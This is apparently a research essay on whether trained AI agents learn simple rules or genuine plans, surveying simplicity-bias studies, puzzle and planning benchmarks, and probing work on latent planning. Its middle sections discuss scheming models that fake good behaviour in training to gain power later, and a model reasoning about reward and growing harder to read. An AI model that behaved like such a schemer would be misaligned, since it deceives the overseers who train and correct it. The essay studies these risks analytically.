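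Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below or above five. A digit's shape gave the answer, apart from some deliberate noise. They also added an easier cue, colour that often matched the answer, and small watermarks that were informative but took a lot of memorizing. They report that as the number of examples grew, networks moved from one type of cue to another in the order the theory predicts.

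If the theory carries over to agents, a bias towards simplicity doesn't permanently favour crude rules. Training would favour "Turn the handle tighter" early on, then a better policy once the agent had met enough taps with worn washers, provided training could find that policy. Like K(rule | agent), the theory's L depends on the learner, since a learner that already knows something about a task needs fewer bits for it. But the experiment used cues in images rather than plans, and no network in it had to choose a sequence of actions.

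*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* lists several quite different measures of simplicity that other researchers have used. Networks tend to learn smooth, slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. Transformers favour functions whose output seldom changes when one part of the input changes, and they seem to be more biased towards simplicity than LSTMs, an older type of network. One line of work holds that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data in RASP, a small programming language designed to match what transformers can compute. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) adds that deep transformers typically learn effects that depend on a few inputs before those that depend on many.

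This last finding is indirectly relevant to rules and plans. A crude rule depends on one or two features of a situation. The first step of a good plan may depend on many at once, such as whether the valve works, whether the washer is worn and whether anyone has a spanner. If the finding extends to such cases, networks would learn rules first, and planning later where the rules leave enough errors to correct. The finding doesn't show which of the two they have at the end of training.

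The strength of the bias also depends on design choices, according to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). The most important is the activation function, the simple operation that each unit of the network applies to its input. The bias suits most real data but can hurt a network's performance on some tasks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with plainer networks on odd-or-even problems. It cites an earlier finding that transformers' bias is so strong that they fail to learn the right rule from some specially built noisy data sets. It also cites networks whose special activation functions make them prefer complex functions.

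Measuring description length in a real transformer is itself difficult. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) says that earlier measures had no proof that they approach the best possible compression as models grow, and constructs one for transformers that has such a proof. Showing that planning takes more bits than rules in a particular language model would require a measure of this kind, and a way to separate the planner from the rest of the weights.

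None of these experiments tested whether training prefers rule-following to planning. Such a test would need a task that a network could learn either way, with matched rewards and some way of telling afterwards which it had learned. Until someone runs one, there is decent evidence that training favours simplicity, in several senses of "simple", but hardly any that rules are simpler than plans in those senses.

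### Clean and messy goals

The estimate of 50 bits for a goal assumes that an agent has a separate place to store one. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith calls this kind of goal-directedness clean. The agent has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of its picture of the world and its ability to reason about means and ends. Changing the goal redirects the engine without altering it. In a messy agent, behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and it may be impossible to say which part is the goal.

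Carlsmith suspects that people fall somewhere between explicit reasoning and heuristics. They can reason their way through a task they have never seen, often passably on the first attempt, but they also reach for a biscuit because they walked past the jar. He expects varied surroundings to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure to be quick in a narrow range of surroundings to favour heuristics. For example, a bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would not work in another market.

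For a messy agent, a five-step plan may take far more than one label to specify. Redirecting the agent from stopping drips to saving water could mean changing its habits of attention and its sense of what a good repair looks like, not just a pointer. Its five-step plans would also differ in difficulty. Those that its heuristics happen to support would require almost no change, while others would require changes throughout the agent. The contractor who manages the building of a house might be messy in this way and still be very good at the job.

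Messiness weakens the inference from "this agent can make long plans" to "this agent has a general planner that it can use for any goal", and K(rule | agent) is small for an arbitrary goal only if the agent has that planner. But messiness doesn't make an agent safe, since, as Carlsmith notes, people are messy and still seek power.

### The price of ten extra steps

A plan takes time to run even when it adds almost nothing to an agent's description. Carlsmith gives figures for this time in the case of the schemer, a model that fakes good behaviour in training to get power later. The schemer has to reason from "I want this later" to "so I should do well in training now", while a model that just wants to do well can skip that step.

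Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 operations in sequence on each input. If a schemer's extra reasoning takes at least ten of them, and the model has to finish it before starting on its task, then the reasoning uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward. The schemer's simpler goal saves some parameters, but very few. If 1% of a trillion parameters represent 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes up about a million. Leaving one out would save at most 0.0001% of the model, and the schemer needs to understand the concept anyway. The share of computation lost is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, so Carlsmith guesses that schemers lose more from the extra reasoning than they gain from a simpler goal.

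The two figures are percentages of different quantities, and training won't necessarily weigh them equally. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". It may not apply to a model that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or that can remember the conclusion. He also thinks that both effects could be too small to matter, since training may not be selective enough for a difference of 0.1% to change the result. How long the developers train the model may matter more.

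A model that stores the conclusion "do well in training" no longer has to derive it, but the stored conclusion takes up parameters, as a goal does. Carlsmith adds that training might then reinforce the stored conclusion directly and drop the goal that produced it, so that the agent follows a rule instead of the plan it started with.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that penalizing models for running time, even heavily, wouldn't reliably rule out deception, because a fast program can still contain a learning process that may turn out to be deceptive.

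By the same figures, a short plan might also take little computation. If an agent's judgement is good enough to settle a five-step plan in ten serial operations, the plan also uses about 0.1% of a forward pass. For a reasoning model the share can be far smaller, because a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows up to ten million operations in sequence, and ten of those are one part in a million. If the model has to write out its deliberation, the share is larger, since ten tokens of planning would be 1% of the chain.

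### What a language model starts with

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger thinks that overhead of this size hardly matters for reasoning models. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, he considers DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns reward as the model attempts tasks. The model could reason at length, knew a great deal about how AI training works and had plenty of room for reasoning its tasks didn't need. Roger, who hadn't run the experiment, predicts with 75% confidence that if the model had started out with a habit of opening each chain of thought with a short passage of scheming, the same amount of training would not have removed the habit, even with a mild penalty on length.

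Yet he saw no sign of scheming in the chains of thought that such models wrote in ordinary training. Roger argues that this is because a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning, and its later reasoning stays close to how people reason. He points out that a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn the original model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a reasoning model. In the terms used above, K(reasoning model | original model) is tiny. He thinks reinforcement learning mostly adds better technique at tasks the model was already attempting.

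He also expects short and long reasoning to resemble each other, since the same weights produce both. If they do, a model that behaves well when it answers immediately is more likely to behave well after a long chain of thought, unless training pushes hard to separate the two. Together, these points led him to lower his estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. He says he can infer little from these points about systems far beyond human ability.

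A commenter who seems to have worked on the study objected that an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning did reason explicitly, and at length, about what would earn it reward. Its reasoning also became harder to read as training went on. Roger replied that those examples came from environments that hinted at rule-breaking, and added "in regular training environments" to his claim. The commenter wasn't satisfied, and suggested instead that models don't scheme because developers don't yet often train them on long tasks, so they haven't acquired goals that reach far enough ahead. On that view, Roger's claim would be less reassuring as training tasks get longer.

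Another objection is that human-sounding text may be only the "frosting" on a process that isn't human. Studies of how language models add numbers have found strange heuristics behind ordinary-looking answers. Roger accepted this objection for single forward passes but said his argument was about the reasoning that models write out.

Even if Roger is right about scheming, starting from a model trained on human writing doesn't favour rules over plans. People write down rules of thumb, but they also write repair manuals and forum posts explaining why you should close the valve before you touch the handle. A model that has learned to predict all of this has already learned a good deal about both, so a five-step plan for a familiar kind of task may add no more bits than a rule would, even if it takes more tokens to write.

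## How many steps reasoning models can plan and carry out

Researchers have used puzzles to measure how many moves reasoning models can make before they make a mistake. A puzzle's rules define what counts as one move, and a computer can check whether each move is legal, whereas the number of steps in a repair depends on who describes it. In the best-known of these experiments, one model made about a hundred correct moves in one puzzle but only four in another.

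### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over each other. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

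The models had to write out every move without help from other software. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each size and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator then played the moves and recorded where each answer first went wrong.

In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, but that size had little to do with the number of moves needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, was almost perfect at the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks (1,023 moves), it typically made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake. But it failed after only about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, which has an 11-move solution.

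These results bear on quetzal_rainbow's claim more directly than METR's data do, because the step counts are exact. Shojaee and colleagues report that the models solved more than half of the tower puzzles that take roughly a hundred moves, but consistently failed the 11-move puzzle. If step accuracy were the same in every puzzle, an agent that completes half of its hundred-step plans would complete about 93% of its 11-step ones.

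The short puzzle isn't hard to search, either. Six people and a boat can each be on either of two banks, which makes 128 arrangements, and a program that tried every crossing and recorded the arrangements it had reached would finish almost instantly. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs were rare in the models' training data. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the three-pair puzzle is an old riddle, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. But the models may not have recognized it when it was about actors and agents.

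The result doesn't refute the claim, because the claim is about agents that design hundred-step plans, and a model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by following a rule.

The study also has no clean test of a five-step plan in River Crossing. Only the version with two pairs takes five moves, and the model's instructions include a five-move solution to it as an example of the format. Even so, in one chain of thought on this puzzle, Claude got confused and saw a problem with a safe position, in which both actors were on one bank and both agents on the other.

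Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models an algorithm for solving the puzzle. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take much less work than inventing one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is decent evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the steps. It is weaker evidence for Checkers Jumping, because the algorithm there tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search.

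### Impossible crossings and long answers

In the same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment's design had caused most of the failures. Lawsen had the idea and ran the tests, but he credits most of the writing to Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic.

His most damaging criticism was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. They have since removed the unsolvable puzzles. They reply that the mistake doesn't affect their conclusion, because the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

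Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. In the first version of his paper, he calculated that 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. The calculation assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves again at every step. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the paper. If the model writes the list once, at about ten tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens, well under 64,000.

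The corrected argument is that models stop early because they wrongly estimate how long their answers can be. In another person's replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Early stopping may explain some of the failures, but it should leave a list of moves that is correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues found mistakes well before the end. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50.

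Lawsen also applies *p*ⁿ to tokens. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues responded by testing DeepSeek-R1 without the randomness language models normally use to choose words. It failed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before, and did slightly worse at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of the puzzles with randomness. But this only partly answers Lawsen, since a model that always picks its most likely next word can still pick the wrong one.

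Lawsen had more success when he asked for a program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models wrote a short function that prints the solution for 15 disks, with "very high accuracy" and in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs probably appear in the training data, so a model can write one without much reasoning. Both sides could be right, because a model may have stored a short description of the solution, as it has many other plans, and still be unable to carry out the steps itself. The distinction matters less for an agent that can run programs, because it can make 32,767 moves with a two-step plan of writing the program and then running it.

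Lawsen also objects that Shojaee and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of moves, although each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought. In Blocks World, they asked models for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution at all. Their simulator accepted any valid solution, but a model that followed the instructions would have been working on the harder problem.

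*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, avoids the dispute about length by leaving out any puzzle whose solution wouldn't fit in the model's output. It also generates new puzzles for each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored only 56% on the ten hardest kinds of task, which include Sudoku, logic grids and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by about 17% when it couldn't use tools. So limited output length can't explain every failure, but these scores average over many kinds of puzzle and don't show how accuracy depends on the number of steps.

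### Eleven hard crossings and 197 easy ones

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of Apple's experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether the length of the answers caused the failures, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, giving the model the current position with each request. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

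This shows that the failures don't come only from the length of the answer. But each short piece may have been harder than it looks, because a model that starts in the middle of the puzzle has to work out how far through the solution it is.

The results for River Crossing were quite different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, with boats for two, three or four people and up to 100 pairs, and ran each one ten times. Gemini had little trouble with boats for two or four, whatever the number of pairs. With a boat for two, no more than three pairs can cross, so Gemini seems to have solved the 11-move puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve.

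It even got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This takes 197 crossings, but they all follow a simple rule. One pair stays with the boat, ferries another pair over, comes back and fetches the next. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rule works without looking ahead.

Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, although the pairs can cross in 11 trips. On the sixth trip of one 11-trip solution, a pair returns to the starting bank. An agent that judged each trip by the number of people on the far bank afterward would never choose that trip.

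So for this model, 197 moves were easier than 11. The number of moves mattered less than whether a simple rule could produce them. If Gemini used such a rule, its success with 100 pairs shows that it can apply a heuristic, and the puzzle with five pairs is the better test of planning.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues similarly argue that puzzles with few valid solutions are the hardest, and that smaller and larger ones are easier. They explain the larger ones by saying that more than five pairs have more ways to cross. That can't be right when the boat holds three, because by the condition given earlier in the same paper, more than five pairs then have no way to cross.

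### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues think that the models in Apple's study knew the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out, because the models followed it correctly for many moves. That is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi but less so for River Crossing, where Claude went wrong after about four moves. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning so that they could study execution alone.

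The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. It then gets some of these words as its plan. In each step, it looks up one word's number and adds it to a running total. The researchers could lengthen the task by giving more words at once or more turns.

With one word per turn and no chain of thought, all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, that chance would not have dropped to 50% until about turn 69, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

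One possible reason is that models do worse as their input gets longer. Another is that they do worse when the input contains their own earlier mistakes, which is called self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues, who coined the term, replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and controlled how many were wrong.

Even when the whole record was correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while very large models were nearly perfect. But all the models, including the very large ones, got worse as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way. A text that contains many arithmetic errors is likely to continue with more of them.

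The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or because the system deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which favours the second explanation, and models without reasoning also did better when the researchers deleted old turns. Telling a model to check its earlier work didn't fully solve the problem.

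Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read another group's notes on why agents had failed, and judged that about 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on a second and 48% on a third looked like self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons. Self-conditioning is still a clear risk for a planner, because a mistake at step three can make step four harder even if the two steps are unrelated.

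In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100.

| Model, with reasoning | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
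|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

The figures in the last column depend on every step being equally accurate. If so, GPT-5 would carry out a five-step plan of this kind correctly about 99.95% of the time, which is as reliable as a simple rule needs to be. But the model is given this plan, and the steps never vary. Without a chain of thought, five steps are close to the limit for models of that generation, so their reliability on short plans depends on extra computation.

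The limit of six may not last. In theory, a network with a fixed number of layers can add up a long list of numbers in parallel rather than one after another. A future model could therefore learn to do the task in very few serial operations, which would show nothing about its ability to carry out steps that depend on one another.

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiplying two-by-two matrices (grids of numbers), which is harder to do in parallel than adding numbers. The models did much better with a chain of thought, without which none could multiply even two matrices. This is the same pattern as before, but the step counts aren't comparable because each step now contains several multiplications and additions.

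### A million moves and a few bad ones

A system can also carry out a very long plan by giving each step to a separate call to a language model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call included only the information needed for its move, so earlier text could not mislead the model.

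The system asked for the same move several times and took the first answer to get *k* votes ahead of every other. Badly formatted answers didn't count, because they often contained other mistakes as well. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

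If *p*, the chance that a model gets a single move right, is only 0.9, the model will almost certainly make a mistake within the first 50 moves without voting. If it votes on each move until one answer leads by eight votes, it makes one mistake in about 43 million moves on average, and would complete the whole tower 97.6% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that small models without reasoning were good enough.

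This is an impressive result about execution, which is how the paper presents it. It provides very little evidence about planning, because the researchers had chosen the steps in advance and each call carried out only one. Anyone who judged the system by the length of its successful plans would credit it with far more foresight than any part of it has.

The formula also shows that voting can lower the success rate. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of eight votes reduces the success rate to about 4%. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one.

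Checkers Jumping does not meet that condition. With *n* checkers on each side, the puzzle takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for twelve. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave several reasoning models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping with twelve or more checkers a side, it got most moves right nearly every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. The newer GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong more than half the time with 15 checkers a side.

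On those moves, a model tends to repeat the same mistake, so extra votes don't help. A plan with one such move will nearly always fail if the system can't go back, however good the model is at the rest. This is the hundred-step plan with one bad step, in a puzzle where every move follows the same strategy. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the difficulty seems to lie more in the models than in the puzzle.

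Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model look ahead when its answers for a single move disagreed. The model wrote out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chose the disputed move by vote. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with up to 13 checkers a side, compared with 11 when it worked one move at a time. Lookahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves, but it made both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 more accurate on the hardest ones.

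This result counts against the assumption that a rule must be easier to follow than a short plan. The model was given the rule, and on the hardest moves it applied the rule more reliably when working out eight moves than when working out one. Pushkin and Abbé think that a bad move can cause an obvious problem a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. They ran o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, so a model that did more reasoning about each move might not need the extra moves.

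### Planning from scratch

In all these execution tests, the researchers gave the model the method. To test whether a model can find a plan itself, researchers have mostly used problems written for classical planning programs such as STRIPS.

Early language models did so badly at planning that several influential papers concluded they couldn't do it. One of the main tests, PlanBench, uses fairly small problems. Its Blocks World tasks, for example, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. According to Shojaee and colleagues, Valmeekam and others found in 2024 that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better on such problems than earlier models.

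By mid-2025 the results were mixed. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward. The models did well on simple tasks but struggled when a plan had to coordinate limited resources.

Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, based on an international planning competition. Some of the Blocks World tasks have hundreds of blocks and need over 1,000 steps. The models couldn't use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. A second version of the tasks replaced every name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string.

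| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. These models are therefore closer to the agent quetzal_rainbow describes than the models in Apple's study were.

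It is less clear how much foresight the plans needed. In Blocks World, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and built the goal from there. This works for any arrangement and doesn't require comparing possible futures. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did best on tasks with repetitive patterns of actions. In Spanner, which has such a pattern, GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all 45 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 38.

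The models did worse in some other domains. In Rovers, where the plan must divide up limited resources, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and the best classical planner solved 34, so the weakness from mid-2025 remains. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Gemini solved 15 tasks and the best planner solved 22. An agent that acts first and corrects itself later does badly at Sokoban because it can't undo a bad push.

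The random names test whether a model has only memorized familiar problems, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognized Sokoban and three other kinds of task from their structure alone. It never recognized the other four kinds, yet it solved 134 of those tasks under random names, compared with 141 under their ordinary names. That is a loss of seven tasks, the same as on the kinds it recognized. If it had depended on recalling known problems, it should have lost more on the kinds it didn't recognize.

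GPT-5.2 did even better against classical planners in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026). It solved all 48 problems in Blocks World and all 48 in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms. The better of two planners solved 22 and 31. The researchers had chosen problems that would strain the planners and gave them only five minutes for each, so the results are better evidence of the model's ability than of the planners'. Both kinds of problem are also well suited to repeating a routine.

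These tests suggest that length alone no longer stops the best models as it stopped the ones Apple tested. But they don't include River Crossing, or many problems that are both short and awkward. PlanBench comes closer to testing such problems, because its tasks are small and some have disguised names. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks in four PlanBench sets without help, and did about equally well on all four.

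GPT-5.4 was less dependable. It solved every task in three of the four sets when it was part of a system of agents built around the formal language that classical planners use, but it did much worse by itself. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% by itself, and its scores varied widely between sets. A success rate of 97% on small, disguised problems is near what *p*ⁿ predicts for an agent that completes half of its hundred-step plans. Other models of about the same age fall well short of that rate.

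## What models work out before they write it down

Most of the models that did well on those planning problems wrote a chain of thought before giving a plan. A model shouldn't need a chain of thought to apply a simple rule. If short plans were just as easy, it should be able to work them out within its forward passes and write down only the plan.

### How much fits in a forward pass

A transformer can do only a limited number of operations in sequence during one forward pass, because results move up through its layers and never back down. To feed a result from the top layer into the bottom one, the model has to write it as a token and read that token on the next pass.

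*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses this limit as a number. It breaks a network into simple operations on one or two numbers each, then counts the longest sequence in which every operation needs the result of the one before. The count is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest, which is close to the 10,000 operations in Carlsmith's imagined network. Doubling the length of the input adds only 20 operations to the largest model's figure, because the network handles tokens in parallel.

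The count covers steps in sequence, not total work. A network with scores for all 100,000 five-step plans in the earlier example could find the best one in 17 rounds of comparing pairs, since each round halves the number left. It would need room for 100,000 scores at once, but not much depth. A network can shorten a chain of lookups in a similar way, by joining neighbouring links into pairs and then pairs into fours, so four rounds cover sixteen links.

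Some problems probably don't allow such shortcuts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result implying that, under assumptions most theorists accept, planning with chance outcomes is one of these problems. But the result is about how the work grows as problems get larger, so we can infer little from it about five-step plans.

Depth alone shouldn't stop a large model from making a five-step plan in one pass. Developers could also raise the limit with a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one token to the next without turning it into text. But these figures are upper bounds, and a trained network may do far less. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a different way to decide where to stop counting, and recommends using the count alongside tests of what models can do without a chain of thought.

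### Reading the answer early

For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. If it predicts well on new examples, the hidden state contains the fact in some readable form.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Liyan Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a probe called Tele-Lens. It takes the hidden state at any point in a chain of thought, adjusts it with a small trained network, and passes it to the part of the language model that normally picks the next word. They trained versions to predict the model's final answer and its next eight tokens, and another that outputs a number to predict the total length of the reasoning. If a model has a detailed plan from the start, all three should be predictable early on.

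They used 12 tasks, ranging from common-sense questions to competition maths and logic puzzles. Their two models were Qwen3-32B, as released, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model reasoned in about 1,000 characters, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B, and they treated its foresight as an upper bound for these tasks.

The clearest result came from Parity, where the model has to say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Both models went through the list one digit at a time. With one digit left to check, the probe could not read the answer from the hidden state and gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model.

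In a second task, Cycle, the model gets a list of one-way links and must decide whether a route connects two points. The answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

These tasks may make the models look more short-sighted than they are, because a model that is about to count the last digit anyway gains nothing by checking it early. Neither task offers a choice of actions, so they test whether a model works out later steps of a fixed procedure in advance, which isn't the same as comparing possible futures. But the models' answers were close to random on both tasks when they had to answer without a chain of thought, which suggests they couldn't have done the whole procedure internally even if it had been useful.

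On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. Liyan Xu and colleagues call this early signal a "gist" and don't think it shows a plan. On almost every task, the early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to answer immediately, and much less accurate than its answers after reasoning.

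The probe could also predict words only a short way ahead. For the trained model, the true token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after that, except on tasks like Parity where the text follows a pattern. Two tokens may be a single word, which is much less than one step of a repair. But predicting exact words is a harsh test of planning, because a plumber can be sure that she will close the valve next without knowing which words she will use to say so. Language models also choose words partly at random, so no hidden state could fully determine them.

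The length of the reasoning was also mostly unpredictable. Parity was an exception, but a longer list requires more counting, and the length of the list is available from the model's input.

Liyan Xu and colleagues then used the probe to decide when a model could skip its reasoning. They let the model write five tokens, and if the probe's confidence in the answer was already high, they stopped the chain of thought and had the model answer directly. This is close to testing which problems a model can handle as it would a simple rule.

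| Model | Common-sense questions skipped | General-knowledge questions skipped | Parity skipped | Average over all tasks | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 12.4% | 0% | 2.8% | −0.03 |
| 7B model trained on the tasks | 40.2% | 30.4% | 0% | 13.3% | −0.47 |

The loss of 0.03 points looks negligible partly because Qwen3-32B skipped so few problems. That is about one extra mistake for every hundred problems skipped, compared with three or four for the trained model. The method probably also misses many problems that a model could answer directly, since it only skips those where the probe is confident. Still, most of the problems it skipped need recall or judgement, and it never skipped the one that needs a long series of exact steps.

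### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can make a model seem to plan further ahead than it does. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model needs no plan to produce it. A powerful probe can also use information in the hidden state to compute an answer that the model hasn't computed. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read.

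In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the second problem. They compressed a network's hidden states into a small set of codes, without specifying in advance what the codes should represent. They then measured the mutual information between codes from different parts of the computation, which is how much knowing the codes from one part reduces uncertainty about the codes from another.

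Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers to find a path through a network of numbered points. In a short version of the task, with two points between the start and the goal, the model's computation before the first word of its answer contained more information about the second point than about the first. They suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. The second point may also just be easier to find, since that only requires looking up once what is joined to the goal.

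In a longer version with four points in between, the early computation also carried a good deal of information about later choices. But when the same kind of network had to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token after the first. How far ahead a network computes seems to depend on what the task requires.

Each path problem had two correct routes and one decoy. On short problems that the model solved, the early computation shared about 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it didn't take as with the decoy. On long problems the ratio fell to about 1.5, and the model solved only 60% of them. (These figures are for models trained in the usual way, to predict one token at a time.)

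This is better evidence that a model compares futures than anything in the Tele-Lens study, but it isn't conclusive. A network might mark every point that connects to the goal, which would make both correct routes stand out without comparing them. The measure also averages over many problems, so it can't show whether the model used the information in any particular one.

### Changing the plan in mid-sentence

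Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing what happens. According to Nainani and colleagues, a team at Anthropic did this in 2025 with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before it began the second line, its internal state contained representations of "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". So the model had chosen its rhyme several words in advance, and the choice affected the words leading up to it.

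*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned this experiment into a general test. A model counts as planning for a later word if it represents that word at an earlier point, and if suppressing the representation changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word. The model counts as improvising if the representation has an effect only when the model writes the word.

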